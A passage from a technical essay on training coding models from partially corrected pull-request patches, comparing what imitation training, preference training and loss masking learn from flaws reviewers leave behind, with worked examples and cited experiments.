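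Here the "positive" examples are flawed lines. When a reviewer replaces a line, we can label the old line as flawed, though some of these labels will be wrong because reviewers also change lines for reasons of taste. The unchanged lines, which are a mixture of sound and flawed code, have no label, and neither does the replacement line. In the page example, the line that sets `start` is better after the edit, but nobody has shown that it is correct. The missing check has no line to label, so its label has to apply to the whole patch.

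If a reviewer finds and fixes a flaw with probability $c$ (equal to $nf$ above), and never changes sound code, then

$$P(\text{changed}) = c \times P(\text{flawed})$$

Dividing the share of patches that reviewers changed by $c$ gives the true rate of flaws. In the example with 100 patches, reviewers changed 12% and $c$ was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which gives the correct 30%. But the merged code shows only the 12%. That figure would be the same if 12% of patches were flawed and reviewers fixed every one, or if 60% were flawed and reviewers fixed a fifth of them. No amount of data of the same kind can show which is true. A company has to measure $c$ separately, for example by planting known flaws or by paying experts to read a random sample of unchanged patches closely.

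It also needs a separate measurement for each type of flaw. Suppose 30% of an agent's patches contain SQL injections and 30% contain unchecked quantities. At the detection rates from the 2021 experiment, reviewers would correct the injections about three times as often. A model trained to predict which lines reviewers change would then wrongly learn that injections are more common, because reviewers notice them more often.

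### What comments and notes add

Review comments can supply some of the missing labels. If the reviewer of the page function had written "this should use a placeholder, but let's do that separately", we would know that the query line is flawed even though it didn't change. A "TODO: reject page numbers below 1" in the code would likewise show that the missing check is a flaw. A comment like "the caller already rejects these" shows that the reviewer judged the flaw acceptable as long as the caller guards against it. A company that keeps only the two versions of the code can't distinguish these cases.

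A discussion thread still open at merge suggests that someone noticed a problem and nobody settled it. A thread marked as resolved without a code change is harder to interpret, because the patch's author may have convinced the reviewer or may have closed the thread without the reviewer's agreement.

General approval adds much less evidence. Duma and colleagues tried to separate short remarks such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me") from technical feedback, but merged the two groups because the people labelling the comments disagreed so often. The merged group made up about 65% of the human comments on agent pull requests, and an unknown share of it is not criticism of the code. Another 28% were instructions to an AI agent. Those that ask for a specific repair are useful because they identify a problem someone noticed.

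When a reviewer comments on one flaw, their silence about similar flaws can also become more informative. Spadini and colleagues showed some developers an earlier reviewer's comment about a missing null check, and 13 of 21 then found another missing check in the same code, compared with 2 of 17 who saw no comment. A comment about a borderline case, which reviewers usually look for anyway, did not clearly change how many found another bug of that kind. Neither comment clearly changed how many found the other type of bug. So if a reviewer pointed out one missing check in a larger patch, we could be somewhat more confident that the patch has no others, but we would learn little about its queries.

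## Relative and absolute evidence of patch quality

The reviewer's edit to the page function is good evidence that the merged version is better than the agent patch. It is much weaker evidence that the merged version is good, since the function still has an SQL injection in it. To keep the two claims apart, let $U(x,y)$ be the quality of patch $y$ for task $x$, written as a single number. *Relative evidence* supports the claim

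$$U(x,y_1) > U(x,y_0)$$

and *absolute evidence* supports the claim

$$U(x,y_1) \ge s(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is a standard that doesn't depend on the agent patch. Page 1 used to skip ten rows and now begins in the right place, which is relative evidence. A test that page 1 holds exactly ten rows would give absolute evidence, because its result would be the same if the agent patch had never existed. The merged version fails that test.

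### Why comparisons can't set the standard

Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, it can't fix their level. If we add the same amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every patch for a task, the preference probability becomes

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)+c(x)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)+c(x)}+e^{r(x,y_0)+c(x)}} = \frac{e^{c(x)}\,e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{c(x)}\left(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_0)}\right)} = P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)$$

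so nothing changes. If the merged version scores 8 and the agent patch 6, people prefer the merged version exactly as often as if the two scored 3 and 1. With a standard of 7, the merged version passes in one case and fails badly in the other, and no number of comparisons between patches for this task can show which case we are in.

This does no harm when the goal is to pick the better of two versions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves that rewards differing only by such a shift also lead to the same best model. It becomes a problem when someone takes the score to mean that a patch is acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

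Comparisons can make us more confident that a patch is good if we already know how often patches are good. Suppose half of all patches meet the standard and someone picks the better of two independent ones. The chosen patch meets the standard 75% of the time, because it fails only if both do. If just 2% of patches meet the standard, the figure is about 4%. The comparisons could look the same in both cases, so we need another source for the share of patches that meet the standard. A correction also raises our confidence less than a choice between independent patches does, because the merged version keeps most of the original text and usually most of its flaws.

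The missing level matters to a company that wants to pick the best merged versions from thousands of tasks. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this kind of selection on answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained some reward models only on the rating differences between answers to the same prompt, and others on both those differences and each prompt's average rating. They then selected the 30% of answers that each model scored highest across 1,123 new prompts. In the larger of two model sizes, training on differences alone gave slightly better rankings of answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the selected answers were rated 0.118 points lower on average. The loss is modest and the answers were general text, but the shift argument also applies to code, and patches may vary more in quality from task to task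 than these answers did.

One remedy is to add a "none of these" option to each comparison and fix its reward at zero, as Rho and Lee (2025) do in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the odds that a person chooses it over "none of these", so a positive reward means people would usually accept it. In their experiments, choosing the best of 32 answers instead of taking a single one more than doubled the number of unacceptable answers that got through. A threshold based on the new reward cut these failures by 70%.

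Reviewers of pull requests already have this option, because they can close a pull request without merging it. A merge is therefore some absolute evidence, but a company can estimate the reviewers' standard from merges only if it also keeps the rejected pull requests. According to a formula that Rho and Lee quote, discarding half of the rejections raises every reward by $\log 2$ (about 0.69), so a patch that reviewers would accept half the time appears to have a two-in-three chance of acceptance. If the company keeps only merges, it has no rejections from which to estimate the standard. Even a complete record shows only the standard that reviewers applied to the flaws they noticed, and the page function met that standard.

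### Learning from answers that are better but not best

Under some conditions, a model can learn a lot from relative evidence alone. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems that learn from users' corrections, such as a few fixed phrases in a machine translation. In each round of *coactive learning*, the system proposes the answer it currently scores highest, the user returns a better one, and the system updates its scores. The user gives no ratings, and the returned answer is usually not the best possible.

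The theory needs some measure of how much users improve things. If $y^*$ is the best possible answer, the condition is

$$U(x,y_1) - U(x,y_0) \ge \alpha\,\big[U(x,y^*) - U(x,y_0)\big] - \xi$$

The left side is the improvement, and the bracket is the gap between the proposal and the best answer. The user has to close at least a fraction $\alpha$ of that gap, where $\alpha$ is above 0 and at most 1. The slack $\xi$ covers cases where the user closes less of the gap or makes the answer worse.

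Suppose a perfect page function is worth 10 points and each flaw subtracts one. The agent patch is then worth 6 and the merged version 7, so the reviewer closed a quarter of the gap between the agent patch and a perfect function, and $\alpha = 0.25$ needs no slack. If the SQL injection subtracts seven points instead of one, the same edit closes only a tenth of the gap.

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure success by *regret*, the average gap over all the tasks so far. Write $g_i$ for the gap on task $i$, $\xi_i$ for the slack, and $N$ for the number of tasks. They prove that

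$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{N}}$$

This assumes that quality is a weighted sum of measurable features of an answer. The vector $w_*$ contains the true weights, which the system isn't given, and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ is its length. The maximum length of a feature vector is $R$.

If $R\lVert w_*\rVert = 1$, quality lies between −1 and 1 and no gap can exceed 2. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and no slack, the average gap is at most 0.8 after 100 tasks and at most 0.08 after 10,000. If the slack averages 0.05, both limits rise by 0.2, and more data of the same kind won't remove that increase.

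The guarantee follows from how the system updates its weights. After each correction, it adds the features of $y_1$ and subtracts those of $y_0$, so whatever the two versions share cancels out. Because the system had proposed the answer it scored highest, each update adds at most $4R^2$ to the squared length of the weights, and after $N$ tasks their length is at most $2R\sqrt{N}$. Users' total improvement equals the dot product of the learned and true weight vectors, which can't exceed the product of their lengths, $2R\sqrt{N}\,\lVert w_*\rVert$. The average improvement per task must therefore shrink towards zero. If users always close at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, the average gap must shrink towards zero too.

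But reviewers can also stop improving patches because they don't see what is wrong. Suppose the agent has learned to avoid every flaw in the page function except the injection, which reviewers never notice. They merge its patches unchanged, so the improvement is zero while the gap stays at $g$, the loss in patch quality from the injection. The condition then holds only if $\xi$ is at least $\alpha g$, which makes the first term of the bound at least $g$. The bound is still true, but it would hold even if the injection appeared in every patch forever.

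If reviewers notice a flaw only sometimes, a weaker guarantee still holds as long as they close a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap on average. If they detect flaws at the rates found in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues and fix 80% of what they notice, $\alpha$ is 0.52 when the only flaw left is an SQL injection and about 0.17 when it is an unchecked quantity. The number of tasks needed to reach a given limit grows with $1/\alpha^2$, so training would take nearly 4 times as many tasks for the injection and about 35 times as many for the unchecked quantity as it would with reviewers who fix everything. These are worst-case limits, and actual learning could be much faster.

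The other assumptions are also hard to meet for code. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) notes that the theory assumes both the user and the system have access to every relevant feature. A system with no feature for "pastes user input into a query" couldn't learn to avoid doing so. The proof also requires each proposal to come from the current system. Updating only after every $k$ tasks multiplies the second term of the bound by $\sqrt{k}$, and the theory doesn't cover a company that trains once on stored merges from an older agent.

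Shivaswamy and Joachims checked that ordinary behaviour yields usable comparisons. Using records of 16 students searching with Google, they moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list. Human assessors judged the new ranking better for about 60% of the searches and worse for about 10%, and most of the rest hadn't changed. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), a longer version of the work, allows negative slack, so an especially good correction can make up for a poor one elsewhere.

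Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. Their method pairs a model's draft with the user's edited version and trains on the pair with DPO. They no longer assume that quality is a weighted sum of known features. The second term in their bound is instead the total error of whatever method learns from the pairs, divided by $\alpha N$. The average gap shrinks only if this error grows more slowly than the number of tasks, which they can't guarantee for large neural networks.

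The method worked well in experiments where an "expert" model played the user. In summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on choices between two of its own summaries. The model improved even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of each draft. In a smaller experiment on film reviews, it kept learning with about 40% of the pairs labelled the wrong way round.

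These results are encouraging for partial corrections, but they provide little evidence about remaining flaws in code. None of the tasks involved programming, and Tucker and colleagues derived the quality score from the expert model itself. The simulated user therefore could not overlook flaws that lower quality, the way a code reviewer can.

### Why the standard depends on the model

Training a model to copy a preferred answer can make the model worse if its own answers are usually better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a preferred answer worth 8 out of 10, a rejected answer worth 6, and a model whose own answers are usually worth 9. The two answers are ranked correctly, but if the model starts to write answers worth 8 half of the time, its average falls to 8.5. A model that usually scores 5 would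 improve to 6.5 in the same way.

The standard for merging a patch therefore differs from the standard for having a model copy it. A project might reasonably merge anything worth 7 or more, but an example worth 8 helps only a model that usually does worse than 8. This mismatch occurs in practice. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used collection in which about 80% of the preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama. Their remedy, anchored preference optimization, accounts for whether the preferred answers are better than the model's own.

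Coding agents have improved so quickly that a company training a new model on last year's merges could easily be in the same position. But a single score can obscure a useful correction. A model that usually scores 9 may make only the page-number error, while a merged version that scores 8 has that line right and other lines wrong. The model could learn from the corrected line even though it shouldn't copy the whole patch.

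### A security fix that leaves another way in

Security fixes often satisfy the relative claim and fail the absolute one. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, describe a bug in Linux in which a damaged or malicious disk could supply a number that was far too large. The first fix rejected any value above a maximum:

```c
int count = be32_to_cpu(aclp->acl_ent);
if (count > XFS_ACL_MAX_ENTRIES)
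    return ERR_PTR(-EFSCORRUPTED);
```

The value on the disk is never negative, but `int` can hold negative numbers. A stored value of 4,294,967,295 becomes −1, which is below the maximum and passes the check. Eighteen days later, a second fix changed the type to `unsigned int`. The first fix was an improvement because it blocked some bad values and let in no new ones, but security requires blocking all of them. Qi and colleagues add that the first fix, already public, could have given attackers a clue. Users may therefore have been in more danger during those eighteen days than before the first fix.

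Among 25,113 vulnerabilities with recorded open-source patches, Qi and colleagues found 641 (2.6%) whose first fix was incomplete. This count, like the counts of follow-up fixes, misses flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Patches for commercial software can be incomplete too. In *A Shortcut to Coercion*, Dahan (2026) reports that Microsoft stopped attackers from running their own code through a Windows flaw, but attackers could still make a victim's computer send login credentials without a click.

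The page function could easily get a fix like this. Suppose the reviewer noticed the query flaw and made the function delete every `--` from the owner's name, because attackers use these characters to turn the rest of a query into a comment. That would stop some attacks, but `' OR '1'='1` contains no `--`, so it would still return everybody's rows.

### A fix that hides a symptom

Sometimes we can't tell whether a version is better until we decide what counts as quality. Suppose a customer called O'Brien reports that the page crashes, and the reviewer makes this change:

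```python
try:
    rows = db.execute(query).fetchall()
except Exception:
    rows = []
```

The merged version leaves the injection vulnerability as exploitable as before, but O'Brien now gets an empty page instead of an error. This is better if $U$ counts crashes, but worse if $U$ counts how often people get the right information or find out that something has gone wrong, because O'Brien may conclude that the data are gone and the developers no longer get an error report.

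Absolute evidence can mislead us here too, because a passing test is evidence only about the behaviour it checks, and a test that only checks for crashes would pass. *FLIMs* (2025), which studies small deliberate changes that researchers make to programs to locate bugs, describes the same effect. Tests often check only part of what a program does, so a change can steer the program around a fault and make a failing test pass.

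Temporary workarounds are a milder case. When attackers could upload dangerous files to Chamilo, a teaching platform, its developers first blocked direct access to the upload folders. They added a filter for the files 16 days later. Qi and colleagues treat the workaround as a real reduction in risk, so the relative claim that the patched code is safer than the original holds. The workaround would still be a poor training example for a model that we want to fix the causes of vulnerabilities.

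### Two errors that cancel

In the cases so far, the merged version was better by at least one reasonable measure of what the program does. When two errors cancel each other out, correcting one of them can break a program that worked. Here is a simplified page function with a second function that calls it:

```python
def get_page(rows, page, size):    # pages are numbered from 1
    start = page * size            # error: counts pages from 0
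    return rows[start:start + size]

def show_page(rows, number):       # number is also counted from 1
    return get_page(rows, number - 1, 10)   # error: subtracts 1
```

`get_page` skips one page too many, and `show_page` asks for one page too few. Together they give the right answer every time. The reviewer reads `get_page`, sees the page-number flaw, and makes the same six-character correction as before, changing `page * size` to `(page - 1) * size`. With 25 rows, visitors to the site now get this:

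| Page requested | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rows 1–10 | No rows |
| 2 | Rows 11–20 | Rows 1–10 |
| 3 | Rows 21–25 | Rows 11–20 |

The merged version has one error fewer than the original patch, but it gets every page wrong. If $U$ measures what visitors see, then $U(x,y_1) < U(x,y_0)$, and a training pair that marks the merged version as preferred is mislabeled. A test of `get_page` alone would appear to support the wrong label, because it would fail before the correction and pass afterwards. Only a test of `show_page` would catch the problem. The corrected line might still be worth learning for other programs, where the calling code has no compensating error.

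A partial correction of this kind contributed to a Patriot missile battery's failure in 1991 to stop an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 people at a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a stored value of 1/10 that was slightly too small. After 100 hours of running, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre. The official report, GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem*, explains that the error made the system look for the Scud in the wrong place.

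If a program subtracts one clock reading from another and both are slow by the same amount, the error disappears. But according to *The Patriot Missile Failure*, programmers had improved the time calculation in only some parts of the code, so the errors no longer cancelled.

It is hard to say how often a correction makes an agent's patch worse, and neither of the following figures measures it. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for finding bugs, cites experiments by Debroy and Wong in which faults interfered with each other in 67% of the programs assessed. That figure includes faults that made each other easier to see, so it doesn't measure how often faults cancel each other out. Qi and colleagues found 119 vulnerabilities where a fix introduced a new bug, but such a fix can still leave the program better overall.

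## What imitation training learns from the remaining bugs

An imitation loss makes every token of the merged version more likely, including those in the remaining flaws. The size of the increase depends on the probability the model already gave each token.

### One training step on the page function

Before writing each token, a language model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

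$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the merged version continues with token $k$, the loss at that position is $-\log p_k$. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_k} = -(1-p_k), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad (v \ne k)$$

To lower the loss, training raises the score of the target token $k$ in proportion to $1-p_k$ and lowers each rival's score in proportion to that rival's probability. Neither change depends on whether $k$ is correct code.

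Suppose that only two tokens are plausible at some position and that the step has size 1. The step adds $1-p$ to the score of the token in the merged version and subtracts the same amount from the other, so the log odds rise by $2(1-p)$. The reviewer's correction first differs from the agent patch at the opening bracket of `(page - 1)`, where the agent wrote `page`. If the model gave the bracket a probability of 5%, one step has this effect:

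$$\log\frac{0.05}{0.95} + 2(0.95) \approx -2.94 + 1.90 = -1.04, \quad\text{a probability of about 26\%}$$

In the query line, the choice comes after `owner = `. A quote mark leads to pasting in the owner's name, and a question mark is the safe placeholder. If the model gave the quote mark 70%, then

$$\log\frac{0.70}{0.30} + 2(0.30) \approx 0.85 + 0.60 = 1.45, \quad\text{a probability of about 81\%}$$

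The table adds the other two flaws, again with invented starting probabilities.

| Place in the function | Token in the merged version | Alternative | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the body | `query` | `if`, to begin a check | 80% | 86% |
| Owner's name in the query | `'` | `?` | 70% | 81% |
| First row of the page (corrected) | `(` | `page` | 5% | 26% |
| End of the slice | `+` | `]` | 60% | 77% |

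The best argument for training a model to imitate merged code is that the corrected token gets the largest update. A model learns most from tokens it didn't expect, and those are often the ones a reviewer had to supply. But when a model is trained on its own corrected patches, it wrote the remaining flawed tokens itself, so it usually favoured them already, and training on the patch reinforces them. After three such steps, the bracket's probability is 77% and the quote mark's is 89%.

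The model can learn to leave out the missing check even though the check has no tokens in the merged function. The function's body begins with `query`, but it could have begun with `if page < 1:`. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising `query` from 80% to 86% lowers `if` from 20% to 14%. A check could also have come before the next line, and the model learns to skip it there too.

Real training steps are much smaller, and the model chooses among many thousands of tokens. All positions share the same weights, so a training step on this function changes what the model writes in other functions. The model could therefore learn to count pages from 1 in other projects, and also to paste names into other queries.

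### What the model learns from many records

A single record always pushes towards its own flaws, but other merged versions may have sound code in the same place. Let $q$ be the share of merged versions that contain a certain flaw, and $p$ the probability that the model writes it. In the two-option case, the average change in the log odds of the flaw is

$$q \cdot 2(1-p) - (1-q) \cdot 2p = 2(q-p)$$

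The average push is zero when $p = q$. If the model can't tell from the task which version to expect, imitation training makes the flaw about as common in its output as in the merged code.

Imitating partially corrected patches can still reduce a model's bugs. Under the earlier assumptions about reviewers, if 30% of an agent's patches start with a given flaw, about 14% of all merged versions would still contain it if it is an SQL injection, and about 25% if it is an unchecked quantity. A model trained to copy all the merged versions would move from 30% towards those rates. For a flaw reviewers never notice, the rate would stay at 30%.

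The choice of training records can make the model worse. Suppose a company trains only on patches that someone corrected, because they seem to have had the most attention. If those patches were worse to begin with and 45% still contain the query flaw, training would raise the model's rate of that flaw from 30% towards 45%.

### Evidence from flawed training code

The best way to find out whether models learn flaws from training code is to change the code and train again. Improta, Tufano and colleagues did this in *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on 4.4 million Python functions from public projects. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known bad patterns, found quality issues in 4.98% of these functions. The researchers then removed those functions and another 0.84% with syntax errors, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the rest.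 Each version wrote the same 551,641 functions from short descriptions.

| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with a quality issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Output with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Test problems solved at the first attempt | 39% | 51% | 50% |

The last two columns give a causal comparison, because the researchers changed only the training data. Cleaning the data cut the share of flawed functions by more than half. The one-point difference on the test problems was not statistically significant. In one case, both models wrote a working function to hash a vehicle's listing number, but the first used MD5, an outdated method, and the second used the more secure SHA-256.

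The first two columns are weaker evidence, since fine-tuning also taught the model the format of the task. They still fit the averaging argument, because training on code with a flaw rate of about 5% lowered the model's own rate from about 7% to about 6%.

Cleaning worked less well on the more serious issues. The total number of issues fell by about 69%, but judging by the breakdown by type, security issues fell by about 45% and correctness issues by about a third. Not all the flaws came from the fine-tuning data. The model often left the parentheses off a function call or wrote an `if` statement with two identical branches, and both mistakes were rare in the functions it had trained on.

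Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to clean the training set and to score the results, so their experiment couldn't measure flaws that Semgrep has no rule for. Code with the extra-row flaw would probably have counted as clean. They also deleted flawed functions rather than repairing them. Deleting a partially corrected patch would remove its three remaining flaws, but also the reviewer's correction.

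An earlier experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, which Improta and colleagues cite, varied the number of vulnerable functions in training sets of fewer than 700. A higher number of vulnerable functions led to more vulnerable output.

Other researchers have looked at whether existing models repeat particular old bugs, but their results are correlational because they did not control what the models trained on. In *Model See, Model Do*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took 16,899 one-statement bugs from Java projects, together with their fixes, and estimated whether the buggy and fixed versions appeared in a large public training set. They estimated that neither version appeared for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%.

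They then gave models the code before each bug and had them continue it five times. In every group, the models reproduced the buggy line more often than the fix. The gap was widest when the training set contained only the bug, and including only the fix helped little.

The bug was more common than the fix even where neither version was in the training set. This may be because every example comes from a place where a programmer wrote the bug, so the preceding code may make it more likely. The bugs that appeared in the training set without their fixes had also survived longer, an average of 14,152 commits compared with 6,169 for the whole collection. They may be mistakes that look especially natural to people and that models are especially likely to generate.

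Whether a model appears to favour the version of the code it saw in training depends on how we measure preference from its probabilities. Perplexity is based on the average loss per token, which imitation training lowers. By this measure, StarCoder2-7B favoured the fix in 62% of pairs where only the fix was in the training set and in 44% where only the bug was, as we would expect if it had learned from whichever version it saw. But by a measure based on the least likely token in each line, it favoured the fix in 68% of the first group and 78% of the second.

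In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), Guo, Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on seven models, using 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. On average, the models wrote a line that matched or resembled the fix 151 times and one that matched or resembled the bug 149 times. They did better on ordinary lines. GPT-4, for example, wrote the exact correct line 12% of the time where there had been a bug and 30% of the time elsewhere.

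Guo and colleagues found that 415 of the 1,043 completions they counted as buggy (40%) were identical to the original bug. The share ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o. They take this as a sign that models memorise bugs, but they didn't inspect the training data, and GPT-4o reproduced the exact fix almost as often as the exact bug (151 times against 152). They also left out bugs whose fix only adds or deletes lines, so the results don't cover missing checks.

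### The case for imitation

Some researchers argue that imitation is the better method for the properties that the remaining flaws violate. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) recommend SFT alone for properties with a verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security. They recommend SFT followed by DPO for properties without one, such as efficiency, where a faster program may always exist.

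Yin and colleagues make a theoretical comparison of what it takes for each loss to reach zero. The SFT loss is zero only if the model writes the preferred answer with probability 1. DPO's loss can approach zero as long as the rejected answer becomes vanishingly unlikely compared with the preferred one. In their example, a model initially gives the preferred answer a probability of 30%, the rejected answer 20%, and a third answer, which isn't in the training data, 50%. If these change to 20%, 0% and 80%, the DPO loss is zero, although the preferred answer is less likely than before. If the preferred answer is correct and the third isn't, the model has become worse.

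They tested the recommendation on six models with up to 7 billion parameters. For training data, they took programming problems with tests, collected solutions by people and other models, and ranked these by the tests they passed. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 20.8% of new problems within five attempts before this training, 27.0% after SFT on the top-ranked solutions, 25.4% after DPO alone, and 25.8% after SFT followed by DPO. SFT beat DPO for all six models, and adding DPO after SFT never improved the overall result.

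SFT also did better than DPO on security. The researchers inserted vulnerabilities into solutions and used the versions without them as the preferred examples. The share of secure output rose from 70–77% before training to 84–90% with SFT and 72–81% with DPO. This is good evidence that imitation works well on code when the examples are correct.

The recommendation assumes that we can verify the best answer and that the preferred example is such an answer. The page function may meet the first assumption, since tests can expose the extra row and the SQL injection. But it fails the second, because the merged version would not pass those tests. The result about zero loss is then a reason for caution, since a model that fits this example perfectly writes the function with all three remaining flaws every time.

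Yin and colleagues' reasoning about properties with no verifiable best answer also applies to a partially corrected patch, because a better version exists that the training data don't contain. But their efficiency experiments don't show whether DPO after SFT would remove the bugs, because the preferred examples had all passed their tests and were just not the fastest possible. Adding DPO raised the share of problems with a correct and efficient solution for four of the six models, by at most 0.4 percentage points, and lowered it for the other two. A later section covers experiments with partial user edits and weak preferred answers, which are closer to the case of the page function.

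### Training only on the changed lines

If the unchanged lines are the problem, a developer can exclude them from the loss. The model still reads the whole merged version, but only the changed lines count:

$$L_{\text{masked}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{1,t} \mid x, y_{1,<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in lines the reviewer changed and 0 otherwise. In the page example, only the line `start = (page - 1) * size` counts. The bracket's probability still rises from 5% to 26%, but the training step no longer directly rewards the quote mark, the extra row or a function body that begins without a check.

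This *loss masking* also changes what the model learns from many records. Suppose that some reviewers replace a pasted name with a placeholder and others leave it. With the full loss, the model learns to produce each version as often as it appears in the merged code. With masking, the model trains only on the corrections, so the placeholder becomes steadily more likely. With enough training, even a flaw that reviewers fix only occasionally would become rarer, but one that they never fix gets no correction.

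The same one-sidedness applies to matters of taste. If one reviewer in ten renames a variable and the rest leave it alone, masked training keeps pushing the model towards the new name, because it ignores the other nine reviewers' decisions to keep the old one.

Masking leaves the flaws in the context, so the model reads the query with the pasted name just before it learns the corrected `start` line. This training step makes the correction more likely after such a query, but doesn't necessarily make the query itself more likely. The step could still affect how the model writes queries, though, because the positions share weights. The model also practices continuing after a vulnerable line as if nothing were wrong, which could matter if we want an agent to go back and repair its own code.

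A changed line can also be flawed. If the reviewer had tried to fix the query by deleting every `--` from the owner's name, the mask would select that inadequate filter for training.

An experiment on program repair suggests that masking unchanged code has a drawback when that code is good. In *PAFT*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a buggy program and write the repaired one, using 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected solutions to programming exercises. Their method finds the tokens that the two programs share and weights them differently from the changed tokens in the loss. The table shows how one model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, did on Defects4J with different weights for the shared tokens and a fixed weight of 1 for the changed ones.

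| Weight of unchanged tokens | Repairs that passed the tests at the first attempt | Average size of a passing edit, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3% | 120.2 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 111.2 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 80.7 |
| 4 | 8.2% | 106.9 |

Leaving out the unchanged tokens produced slightly fewer successful repairs and larger edits than counting them equally. These differences are small and come from a single model. Yang and colleagues also treated the corrected programs as complete repairs, so almost all the unchanged code was worth copying. The result could be different for partially corrected patches.

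The zero-weight run also wasn't a pure test of masking, because the loss still included the prompt, which contained the buggy program. If a developer masks flaws but puts the agent patch in the prompt and includes the prompt in the loss, the model still learns to write the agent patch, with all four flaws. A developer might choose this setting because adding the prompt to the loss raised successful repairs from 6.1% to 7.4% in an earlier step of the same experiment.

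### Models that learn to edit a patch

Instead of writing the function from the task alone, a model can learn to turn the agent patch into the merged version. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_{1,t} \mid x, y_0, y_{1,<t})$$

The agent patch $y_0$ is now part of the input, and the model mostly copies it. The page example teaches the model to copy the query, correct the `start` line, copy the extra row and stop. An editing model learns how often reviewers fix a flaw in the patch they review, whereas a model trained to write the function learns how often merged code has a flaw.

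At the rates used above, reviewers fix about 52% of SQL injections and 17% of unchecked quantities. An editing model that imitated them perfectly would fix these flaws at the same rates, even if it could recognise every one. If a coding tool always used the model's most likely output, it might never fix unchecked quantities, because leaving them alone would be the more likely choice.

Preservation-aware training, the method in *PAFT*, could make this worse. Rewarding copying makes sense when repairs are complete, because models tend to rewrite code that already works. Giving unchanged tokens double weight led to more successful repairs and smaller edits. But the method identifies code to preserve only by comparing the two versions, so it would also include the pasted name and the extra row. In the page example, copying each of these tokens would count twice as much as writing the reviewer's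 bracket.

The model would then learn to stop editing too early. This is an inference, since Yang and colleagues didn't train on partial repairs. But even in their setting, raising the weight on copying from 2 to 4 reduced successful repairs from 10.1% to 8.2%, which they attribute to the model learning less from the edits.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) found another weakness in models that imitate small repairs. They inserted between one and ten bugs into each of 4,141 working programs and trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to undo them. After supervised fine-tuning, the model repaired 93.2% of test programs with the types of bug it had trained on, but only 45.8% of those with other types. Its score on a general coding test also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

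The SFT model changed fewer tokens than the reference repair did in 21.3% of its successful repairs of unfamiliar bugs, compared with 8.5% across all the training methods. This could mean that the model stops early, but these repairs all passed the tests, so some may just be more concise. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many failed repairs were incomplete and how many were wrong in some other way.

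Reinforcement learning did much better on the unfamiliar bugs, repairing 78.2% of them, and left the general coding score almost unchanged. It rewarded the model for passing the program's tests and penalized unnecessary changes. A small edit therefore earned nothing for being small if the program still failed its tests, whereas imitation training on a partially corrected patch rewards the model for reproducing the reviewer's incomplete edit.

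## What preference training learns from the remaining bugs

DPO also raises the probability of the merged version's tokens, but it lowers the probability of the agent patch's tokens, and in the page example the two versions share nearly all their tokens. Whether the two effects cancel for a given flaw depends on where the flaw is relative to the reviewer's edit.

### The gradient on the page function

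Let $m$ be the number inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. It equals $\beta$ times the lead that the merged version has gained over the agent patch since training began, measured in log probability. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at one half and shrinks as the lead grows.

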